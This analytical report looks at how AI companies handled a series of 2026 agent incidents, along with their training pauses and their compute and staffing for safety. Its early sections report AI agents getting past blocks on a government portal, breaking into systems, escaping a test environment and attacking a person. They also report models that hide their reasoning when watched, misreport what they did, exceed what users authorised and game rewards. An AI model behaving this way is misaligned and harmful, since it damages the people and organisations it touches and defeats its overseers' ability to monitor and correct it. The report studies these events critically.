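Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests that the models may have explained away evidence that they were on the real internet. The institute's follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), suggests that this explanation is incomplete. When researchers replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often.

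In this case, an outside body with its own access found the problem and published it, but that access depended on Anthropic's consent. Weeks after the institute's report, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first, according to eWeek. The company said it was working to expand access to the model.

### The 84 days before OpenAI told Australia

On 18 June, before the Hugging Face breach, an OpenAI agent also got past repeated blocks on an Australian government statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved files that were not public. OpenAI's researchers had asked it to study public spending on medicine. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The company emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 84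 days after the breach.

OpenAI may not have known about the breach for up to 55 of those days. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) showed, from documents tabled in Australia's parliament, that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. OpenAI couldn't report a breach it hadn't found, but a gap that long suggests it wasn't watching its agents closely.

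The other 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI knew its agent had entered a government system, but waited four weeks before emailing a public inbox meant for security tips. The agency didn't see the message until the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. The Australian government also lost some time, but much less than OpenAI.

On 16 September OpenAI published six reports on misbehaviour by its models, but none covered the Australian case. OpenAI puts cases that affect other organisations on what it calls a slow track, for security reasons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Security is a sensible reason to delay telling the public, because attackers could exploit an unfixed weakness, but it doesn't justify a delay in telling the victim, who has to fix it.

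Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese said Sam Altman had acknowledged that OpenAI's protocols weren't good enough. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologised to members of the Australian parliament (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

### OpenAI's pauses and the model it withheld

From August the companies announced a series of pauses and delays:

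| Announced in 2026 | What the company did | What prompted it | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI slowed development of Astra | Test results showing strong hacking ability | Released on 3 September |
| 18 August | OpenAI paused some training of its latest models | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's results | Two weeks |
| 31 August | Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments | Its own incidents and the British test | Several weeks |
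| Late September | OpenAI halted training and testing of its most advanced models | A model reached the open internet | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards |
| 28 September | OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | Deceptive behaviour in internal tests | Launch cancelled |
| 30 November | Anthropic delayed training its next model | No specific incident | At least six weeks |

Astra's slowdown is good evidence that a safety framework can affect a company's decisions. Tests suggested that the model might have reached the "critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which required the company to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing a model over cyber risks.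 OpenAI also voluntarily told the White House about the delay.

The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on models that OpenAI intended to release. The company's largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI described "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no figure. Some of this was unavoidable because the company had to repair research systems that its own agents had broken into, so it is hard to tell how much progress OpenAI chose to give up.

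OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause. A limited set of organisations got access first, and paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI gave only a small group of trusted testers access to the model's strongest hacking abilities.

In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) praises the pause but criticises the release. Safety testers found that Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. They told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Restricting the hacking features dealt with one known danger but not with the testers' broader doubt, and nothing required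 OpenAI to wait until someone could resolve that doubt.

OpenAI paused training for the second time in late September, after a model escaped its test environment and reached the open internet. This was the first such escape since OpenAI had strengthened its protections. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again, Israel National News reported.

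Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review that the known escapes came from one cluster of activity in May and June, involving a few models and test procedures that OpenAI had since dropped. That fairly describes the Hugging Face and Australian breaches, but it is less reassuring about the September escape, which happened after the company had changed its procedures. Chen also said OpenAI had moved some computing power from training to safety work.

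OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of self-restraint than either pause. The company acted on internal test results, before any customer could use the model. In those tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond what users had authorised, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and announced the cancellation the day before its annual developers' conference, when a new model would have been especially welcome.

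The commercial sacrifice was probably modest, though. OpenAI had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to its range the week before and promised more models soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. By November, thezvi was reviewing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. A model can also escape from a laboratory even if it is never released, so holding back a release does little to prevent incidents like those in the summer, which happened during training and testing inside the companies or in evaluators' hands.

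### Anthropic's delay

On 19 August, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported Anthropic's view that it did not need to slow down. Twelve days later, Anthropic revealed that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, and the pause probably overlapped with that statement. Both could be true, since a company can stop some training without slowing its overall progress. But the episode suggests that outsiders may learn little about what is happening inside a company from its public statements about pace.

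Anthropic showed some restraint before the incidents became public. In February it discarded three days of training on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. It also moved some product engineers to security work. These steps took time and had no obvious publicity value at the time. Anthropic admits that they missed some flaws, which it thinks may have contributed to the summer's incidents.

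On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced three further measures:

1. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage of building a model, from November to January at the earliest. It wants to improve security and alignment first, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by then.
2. It paused general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.
3. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt.

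Amodei said no particular incident caused the six-week delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He called the delay substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If they are that close, Anthropic gave up a meaningful part of any lead it had.

The gain in safety may be much smaller than the commercial cost. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The figure is probably this low partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay. The estimate depends heavily on assumptions about how AI research works, but even if the true figure is five times higher, the postponement would be only 10 to 15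 days. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to make its models harder to steal or better behaved.

Outsiders also have trouble confirming that the delay happened as Anthropic describes it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin. It still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company's October prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. That useful check came from securities law rather than from any of Anthropic's safety promises.

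Anthropic kept releasing models in the meantime. Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, ten days after Amodei first called for the industry to slow down, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading. The shares rose 15.9% on the day Anthropic announced the delay. Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the stock that same day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay. Still, investors showed no sign of punishing the company for it.

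### The companies that kept going

Anthropic and OpenAI could not slow the whole field alone, and their rivals mostly continued. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Yet in September, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Altman and xAI's Elon Musk had all supported Amodei's call for a slower pace, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Their support committed them to little because nobody had arranged a coordinated slowdown.

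In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some in the industry saw the August pauses as a direct result of the letter. If they are right, the companies were responding to pressure from their own staff as well as to the hacks.

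Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. The record mostly supports him. Astra's slowdown followed a published rule, but the other pauses and delays largely depended on executives' judgement at the time. No outside body set the conditions for resuming, although Reuters reported in December 2026 that the European Commission plans to investigate both companies.

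A company may be able to act without waiting for its rivals to agree. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued that each laboratory can slow the others by slowing itself, according to Transformer. OpenAI's disclosure in the summer offers some support for this, since it led Anthropic to find its own incidents. Google's autumn releases suggest that the effect has limits.

### What employees said, and how the companies replied

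Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, then personally estimated a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade, though he judged current models to be low-risk. Since a senior employee who stayed also takes the risk seriously, Coxon's resignation is better evidence of insiders' concern about AI than of any particular failing at Anthropic.

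David Robinson, who spent more than three years at OpenAI and led work on its safety reports, wrote in The Atlantic that the company fixes safety problems only once they emerge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear engineering and aviation, where designers add backup protections so that a single failure can't cause a disaster. He also cited a recent case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent.

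OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026). Robinson's charge fits the expansion of monitoring after the Hugging Face breach and the second pause after another escape, but is less consistent with Astra's slowdown and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, when OpenAI acted on warning signs from its own tests.

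On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

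Without the underlying messages, outsiders can't tell which side is right. A company may legitimately punish employees for mishandling secrets, even if they shared them with an evaluator the company invited in. But the three researchers also wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. That would be damaging even if the company had good grounds to dismiss them. OpenAI employees had noticed the agents' misbehaviour in late May, weeks before the leaders handling the July outage understood it. Evaluators such as METR learn about warnings like that partly from staff who feel free to talk.

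## What share of their computing power do AI companies give to safety?

Anthropic gave about 6% of its R&D compute to safety work during one week of July 2026, or roughly 4% of all the compute it uses. No other frontier developer has published a figure as clear. OpenAI has published two percentages for 2026, but one describes a shift of resources and the other describes the extra compute used for monitoring, so the total share it gives to safety is still unknown. In 2023, OpenAI also made the best-known promise about safety compute, but people close to the team that was meant to receive the compute said the company fell far short. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have not published a comparable figure.

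### Anthropic's week in July

On 17 September, five days after its chief executive called for the industry to slow down, Anthropic released its measurement of the share of its AI R&D compute that went to safety from 13 to 20 July. The measurement left out the chips that serve customers. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) as examples of safety work.

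Soni reported that Anthropic calls the figure conservative because work that serves safety and capabilities equally is counted as capability work. The effect of this rule depends on how much of that mixed work there was. Suppose 6% of R&D compute went mainly to safety and another 4% served both aims equally. Anthropic would report 6%, but a company that counted half the mixed work as safety would report 8%, and one that counted all of it would report 10%. Under Dean and Larsen's stricter rule, Anthropic's share would probably be below 6%.

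It also isn't clear whether the 6% includes monitoring. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time. One system screens each action before an agent takes it, another reviews the agents' activity afterwards, and both need chips. Ghaffary described the compute in question as going to "safety monitoring", but every example in Infobae is a type of research. If the 6% leaves out monitoring, Anthropic used more compute to keep its models safe than that figure suggests.

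A single week is a weak basis for judging a company's priorities, because large training runs start and stop. Suppose one run took 40% of R&D compute during the sample week and safety took 6%. If the run ended and Anthropic divided the freed chips among its other projects in proportion to what they already used, safety's share would rise to 10%, even though nobody had decided to give it a higher priority.

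The week behind the 6% figure ended a day before OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and ten days before Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own. Anthropic later paused its higher-risk training for several weeks. The figure therefore probably reflects Anthropic's priorities before the summer's incidents had much effect on them, and the share in August could have been quite different.

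Anthropic also chose the week itself and published the result two months later, so it could have picked a week that made it look good. There is no sign that it did, and a company trying to impress people would be unlikely to choose a figure of 6%, but readers have no other week to compare it with.

Regular publication would solve much of this problem, and Anthropic has said it will keep publishing the measurements. It also plans to bring outside evaluators into the company and wants them to monitor the measurements. Anthropic expects its numbers to change if developers agree to slow down together.

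Compute could play a part in such an agreement. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. This is more convincing for total compute than for the share used for safety. An auditor can compare the number of chips a company claims with its leases and electricity use. To find out whether those chips were used for safety research, the auditor would have to examine the code and data behind each job and judge its purpose.

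### What the 12% refers to

Anthropic also published a 12% figure, which news outlets have explained in two ways. According to Soni, Business Today, Infobae and Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה*, 12% of the compute used for AI-driven R&D went to safety. AI-driven R&D is research that AI agents carry out largely by themselves. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* says AI-driven R&D made up 12% of all R&D compute.

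The first explanation is almost certainly right. Four outlets in three languages gave it. Ghaffary also wrote that between 6% and 12% of compute went to safety "depending on the type of research being done", which makes sense only if both numbers are shares of compute that went to safety.

So safety had about twice as large a share of AI-driven research as of R&D overall. Anthropic's overall safety share is still 6%, not 12%, because the R&D total already includes the AI-driven work. That work can't have used more than half of the total, since 12% of anything larger would exceed the 6% that safety received altogether. If it used a quarter, for example, safety got 12% of that quarter and 4% of the rest.

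One possible reason for the gap is that people probably still direct most of the largest training runs, which use enormous amounts of compute to make models more capable. AI agents may spend more of their time on smaller experiments, where safety research can more easily make up a large share of the compute. The 12% figure is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic steers its agents towards safety.

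### From R&D compute to all compute

Tom's Hardware estimated that R&D and internal use took at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. The share could be as high as 73%, depending on how much free access to Claude cost. Six percent of that share is 4.0% to 4.4% of all compute.

Six percent of the R&D spending comes to at least $14 million a week, or about $360 million over the half-year. This figure is rough because it applies one week's safety share to six months of spending. "Internal use" may also include employees using Claude for work that Anthropic wouldn't count as AI R&D.

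OpenAI serves more customers, so the same calculation gives a lower result. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and customers in 2025, after giving a larger share to R&D in 2024. If OpenAI had used 6% of its R&D compute for safety in 2025, that would have been 3% of all its compute. The same 6% in 2024 would have been a little over 4% of all its compute, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $5 billion for R&D compute and reported cloud spending of $6.8 billion. Safety's share of all compute can therefore fall as a company gains customers, even if its share of R&D compute stays the same.

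Epoch AI's estimates of the companies' total compute vary in quality. OpenAI's is the most solid because the company has disclosed its computing's electrical power use, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the group converts this power into a number of chips based on which chips Nvidia was selling as OpenAI expanded and how much power each kind needs. The group then expresses the result as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip.

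The method gives about 1.74 million H100 equivalents for OpenAI at the end of 2025. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending gives a similar figure, 1.64 million.

Anthropic's total is less certain. Epoch AI relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, and OpenAI had an interest in how investors saw its rival. That would be about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year might explain the difference.

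An error in the total number of chips greatly affects the estimate of how many are used for safety, but it affects the percentage much less, because that depends on how a company divides its chips.

It is harder to decide which chips to count. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on chips that Epoch AI thinks could equal as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Adding that many would reduce R&D from 50% to 40% of the total, and the hypothetical 3% for safety to 2.4%. But OpenAI probably can't move those chips to research, so leaving them out makes more sense if the aim is to learn about OpenAI's priorities.

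Dean and Larsen's proposal for compute disclosure includes an invented company that shows how much the choice of total can matter:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| R&D that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Other R&D | 4% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which look for misuse | 4% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer use that also feeds into training | 2% |
| Idle | 7% |

If all the "other R&D" is safety research, this company could truthfully report that safety gets 4% of its compute or 5.9% of its R&D compute. If it also counted the classifiers, it could report that safety gets 8% of its compute. Its R&D happens to be divided much as Anthropic's was in July.

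### OpenAI's two figures for 2026

The claim that OpenAI moved 5% to 10% of its compute from training to safety comes from Mark Chen's interview with MIT Technology Review. Chen, an OpenAI executive, was describing a decision, whereas Anthropic's figure came from a measurement with stated dates and a rule for counting mixed work.

Chen seems to have meant 5% to 10% of all OpenAI's compute. If R&D still takes about half of the total, that would be 10% to 20% of R&D compute, well above Anthropic's 6%. But people at AI companies often say "compute" when they mean only the part that researchers use. If Chen meant R&D compute, the shift would be only 2.5% to 5% of the total.

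On either reading, the figure describes a change. OpenAI's safety researchers were already using some compute before the shift, and we can't work out their current share without knowing how much. Gaining another 5% of all compute would bring them to 7% if they started with 2%, or to 15% if they started with 10%.

The shift was probably large in absolute terms. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Five percent of that would be $2.5 billion a year, several times what Anthropic would spend at its July share and first-half rate of spending. This assumes that Chen was referring to all of OpenAI's compute and that OpenAI keeps the chips on safety work, which it hasn't promised to do.

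OpenAI's other figure, the 20% overhead for monitoring, applies only to the work the monitors cover. For every 100 hours of chip time spent on that work, OpenAI needs about 20 more for the monitors. Constantin reported that OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers.

The share of OpenAI's total compute used for monitoring depends on how much work the monitors cover. If that work uses a tenth of the company's compute, monitoring uses another 2%, and if it uses half, monitoring uses another 10%. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to more of its tests, so monitoring probably uses more compute overall even if the 20% rate hasn't changed.

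| Figure | What it counts | What it is a percentage of |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 6% | Safety work in one week of July | R&D compute |
| OpenAI, 5% to 10% | Compute moved from training to safety | Probably all OpenAI's compute |
| OpenAI, about 20% | The added cost of monitors | The compute used by the work they monitor |

Adding OpenAI's two figures to get 25% or 30% would be a mistake even if both were shares of the same total. Some of the compute that moved to safety may now run the monitors, so the sum would count it twice.

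We also can't conclude from either figure that OpenAI puts more into safety than Anthropic does. The 6% is mainly for research, while much of OpenAI's extra compute may go to monitoring its own agents. Monitoring is valuable, as the Hugging Face breach showed, but it is partly a requirement of running agents that the company doesn't fully trust. A company could use more compute for monitoring every year because its models were becoming more dangerous, without learning much about how to make them safer.

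### The Superalignment pledge

OpenAI made a much more ambitious promise on 5 July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* said the company would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to working out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI set up a team under Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, and gave it four years to solve the problem.

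The words "secured to date" limited the promise to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, though many people took it to mean a fifth of all the company's compute. OpenAI was growing fast, so that fixed amount would soon become a small part of the total.

Suppose OpenAI had one unit of compute in the first year and set aside a fifth of it, and then set aside the same amount in each of the next three years. If its total compute tripled every year, the pledge would work out like this:

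| Year | Total compute | Set aside | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.2 | 20% |
| Second | 3 | 0.2 | 6.7% |
| Third | 9 | 0.2 | 2.2% |
| Fourth | 27 | 0.2 | 0.7% |
| All four | 40 | 0.8 | 2% |

If OpenAI's computing power triples every year, the 20% pledge comes to 2% of the compute it would use over four years. That growth rate is realistic, since OpenAI's electricity use roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025. Its computing power grew faster because newer chips do more with the same electricity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in each of those years, and at that rate the pledge would come to a little under 1%.

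On an even less generous reading, OpenAI promised a fifth of one year's compute in total, spread over four years, which would be 0.2 units out of 40, or 0.5%. But "secured" could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would make the promised amount larger. The post didn't give a schedule or say how OpenAI would calculate the 20%.

Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount. Its article, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, relied on about half a dozen people familiar with the team. They said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips, and that nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%.

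The sources were anonymous, but Leike had said something similar publicly when he resigned a few days earlier. He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken a back seat to products. As the team's leader, he was in a good position to know, but he was leaving after a disagreement with the company's leaders and didn't give a number. Published records of the team's chip use could have shown how much computing power it received.

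On the available evidence, OpenAI failed to keep the promise when doing so was hardest, which makes the shortfall more significant. In the first year, a fifth of the 2023 compute was still a large part of what OpenAI had, and product teams couldn't use any chips given to the team. By the end of 2025, the same amount would have been easy to spare, because a fifth of the roughly 103,000 H100 equivalents OpenAI had at the end of 2023 would be only 1.2% of its fleet.

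Sutskever also left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days, less than eleven months after announcing it. The company moved the remaining members to other research groups. Leike joined Anthropic.

OpenAI didn't formally abandon its 20% pledge. After a group of US senators asked whether it would honour it, Sam Altman wrote in August 2024 that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. He presented this as the promise made in July 2023, but that promise was for research on controlling superintelligent AI, while "safety efforts" could include ordinary work such as filtering harmful requests. Altman also left out that the original 20% applied only to computing power "secured to date".

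Without those words, the promise could mean 20% of all the computing power OpenAI uses, ten times the 2% in the example above. But OpenAI could also count many more activities towards that share, which would make it easier to reach. Neither of OpenAI's figures for 2026 shows whether the company has reached 20%.

The percentage of computing power a company gives to safety can be a poor guide to how much research it can do. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of about 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025. Four percent of that is nearly 48,000, more than twice as many as 20% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2023. Anthropic's share could therefore supply more computing power than the fixed amount OpenAI originally pledged.

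### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Outsiders can estimate the other leading developers' total compute, but there is no published figure for the share that goes to safety. Epoch AI's median estimates of total compute at the end of 2025 are below. Epoch lists xAI as SpaceXAI, the name of the business since it became part of SpaceX.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% range | Safety compute disclosed |
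|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Two partial figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | None |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 6% of R&D compute for one week |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | None |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | None |

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because both laboratories belong to companies that use AI chips for many other purposes. Google rents chips to outside customers, including Anthropic, and Meta uses chips to recommend posts and advertisements. Epoch AI tries to count only the computing power used for frontier AI and basic research, but it isn't sure how much of DeepMind's work supports Google's ordinary business.

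This would make a safety share from either company hard to interpret unless the company said what total it was using. Suppose Google disclosed that safety research used the equivalent of 50,000 H100s. That would be about 5% of DeepMind's compute at the low end of Epoch AI's range, 2% at the high end, and an even smaller share of all Google's chips.

SpaceX, xAI's parent, raises a similar question because it has begun renting some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. xAI's safety work would be a larger share of the chips xAI uses itself than of a total that includes the chips SpaceX rents out. Counting only the chips xAI uses is more useful for judging its research priorities, but a company could also switch to that measure to make an unchanged safety programme look larger.

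Anthropic's 6% is an unreliable guess for these companies. Anthropic got the highest overall grade in the summer 2026 AI Safety Index, while xAI got an F, so xAI is unlikely to give safety a similar share. Google DeepMind's share is harder to guess. The company has published a detailed safety framework, but that doesn't show how many chips its safety researchers get.

Even if all five developers published their shares, the figures would leave out much of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five together probably used less than half.

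## How many people and how much money go to AI safety?

About 3.4% of staff at four leading AI developers worked on safety in March 2026, according to a count by the research firm Glass.ai based on public information. The true share could easily have been twice that, because public profiles often don't show what someone works on. Spending is harder to estimate. Anthropic's stock-market prospectus gives its total compute bill but apparently not its spending on safety. A rough calculation suggests that its safety research used about $360 million of compute in the first half of 2026, or 2% of the company's operating costs. Global figures are even less reliable, and the ratios people quote from them often compare unlike things.

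### The Glass.ai count

Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, found 373 people doing safety-related work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, which it estimated had more than 11,000 employees between them. It searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. Parmy Olson, a columnist at Bloomberg Opinion, turned to the firm after the companies declined to give her staff numbers. She published the results on 18 March in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), which Mint reprinted in full.

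Glass.ai defined safety broadly, counting people who align models with human values, keep the systems secure, or try to stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis. It also counted some people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", which AI companies give to many kinds of researchers and engineers. Olson doesn't explain how Glass.ai decided which of them worked on safety.

Some of the 373 may not belong in the count, because Glass.ai included safety fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Olson describes all 373 as working full time on safety, but bounty participants usually don't, and they probably aren't among the 11,000 employees either.

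Other errors make the count too low. Some employees have no public profile, and others have one that doesn't describe their work. An engineer who spends two days a week on safeguards might list only a product team. Olson acknowledges that the count probably misses some relevant staff at each company, and the people it misses may well outnumber those it wrongly includes.

If the four companies had exactly 11,000 employees, errors of different sizes would change the result as follows:

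| Assumption | Safety staff | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of those counted did other work | 280 | 2.5% |
| The count was right | 373 | 3.4% |
| Glass.ai missed a third of safety staff | 560 | 5.1% |
| Glass.ai missed half | 746 | 6.8% |
| Glass.ai missed three quarters | 1,492 | 13.6% |

If safety staff made up a fifth of employees, Glass.ai must have missed about five out of every six of them. That seems unlikely unless the companies define safety work much more loosely than Glass.ai did. Safety was therefore probably a small minority of the work at these companies, though the count is too rough to distinguish 3% from 7%.

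OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson that the estimates were too low, but again declined to provide their own. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team. xAI didn't reply.

Anthropic's objection was the most specific. Glass.ai had found 119 safety staff there, nearly a third of the total for all four companies. Anthropic said this figure "materially understates" how many of its people reduce AI risks as their day job. It also said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams.

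If Glass.ai overlooked people whose main job is safety, Anthropic could count them and publish the number. Safety work spread across many teams is harder to measure because the company would have to estimate hours. For example, 300 engineers who each spend a tenth of their time on safety do as much safety work as 30 full-time staff. But Anthropic later sorted a week of its compute into safety and other work, so it could presumably make a similar estimate for its employees.

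As with compute, the share of staff working on safety depends on which total is used. The 11,000 include people in sales, law and finance, and the sales teams are growing. Epoch AI analysed job postings and found that sales and related jobs rose within a year from 17% to 31% of open roles at Anthropic, and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI.

If companies fill their open roles in this pattern, safety's share of staff can fall even if no safety researcher leaves. For example, if a company with 50 safety staff among 1,000 employees hires 250 salespeople, the share falls from 5% to 4%. Comparing safety staff with only researchers and engineers would be a better way to judge research priorities. If researchers and engineers made up half of the 11,000, Glass.ai's figure of 373 safety staff would be 6.8% of them.

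A low headcount also doesn't have to mean little influence. Olson notes that one person was the main author of the 84-page constitution that guides Claude's behaviour, and that a core team of roughly a dozen, at a company of about 4,000, did most of Google DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on protein folding. She sees both as examples of companies winning outsized attention for modest investments, but the work was also important in both cases. Staff numbers are therefore better evidence of a company's priorities than of what its safety researchers achieve.

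### Anthropic's transfer of staff to safety

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described several voluntary steps as demonstrating the principles he wants written into law, including moving more of Anthropic's staff to safety. The company had already reassigned "dozens" of employees and was moving "over 100 more", according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

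Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the first group consisted of technical staff, mostly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. The second group includes some senior technical leaders. Both groups are to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards.

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The group of 100 is about 2% of the company, and the two groups together are about 3% if "dozens" means 50.

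Anthropic has declined to publish how many safety staff it had before the 150 transfers, so it is hard to tell how much they add to its safety work. If Glass.ai's figure of 119 was right and hadn't changed since March, the transfers would more than double the safety staff, to about 5% of the company. If Anthropic already had 500 safety staff, the same transfers would increase that number by 30%, to about 12% of the company.

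Moving capability researchers to safety work is a stronger sign of commitment than hiring the same number of new safety researchers, because a company that hires can keep all its capability researchers where they are. Anthropic moved people from the teams that make its models more capable, while it was also delaying the training of its next model. The delay may have made some of them easier to spare, so it matters how many stay on safety work once training starts.

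Some of the work will also protect Anthropic's business. Mathur reports that the company has set up restricted computing clusters to prevent the theft of model weights and plans to use similar ones to protect its algorithmic secrets. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Stolen weights would endanger the public, so it is reasonable to count this work as safety, and Glass.ai also counted security. But a company that didn't care about the public would still protect its trade secrets, and a stricter definition of safety would exclude some of the people who do this work.

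### What Anthropic's prospectus discloses

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. The company's prospectus was an opportunity to state that fraction in dollars.

Anthropic told investors in a draft disclosure that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, but not how much it had invested in safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The draft listed $12.65 billion in operating expenses for 2025, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure.

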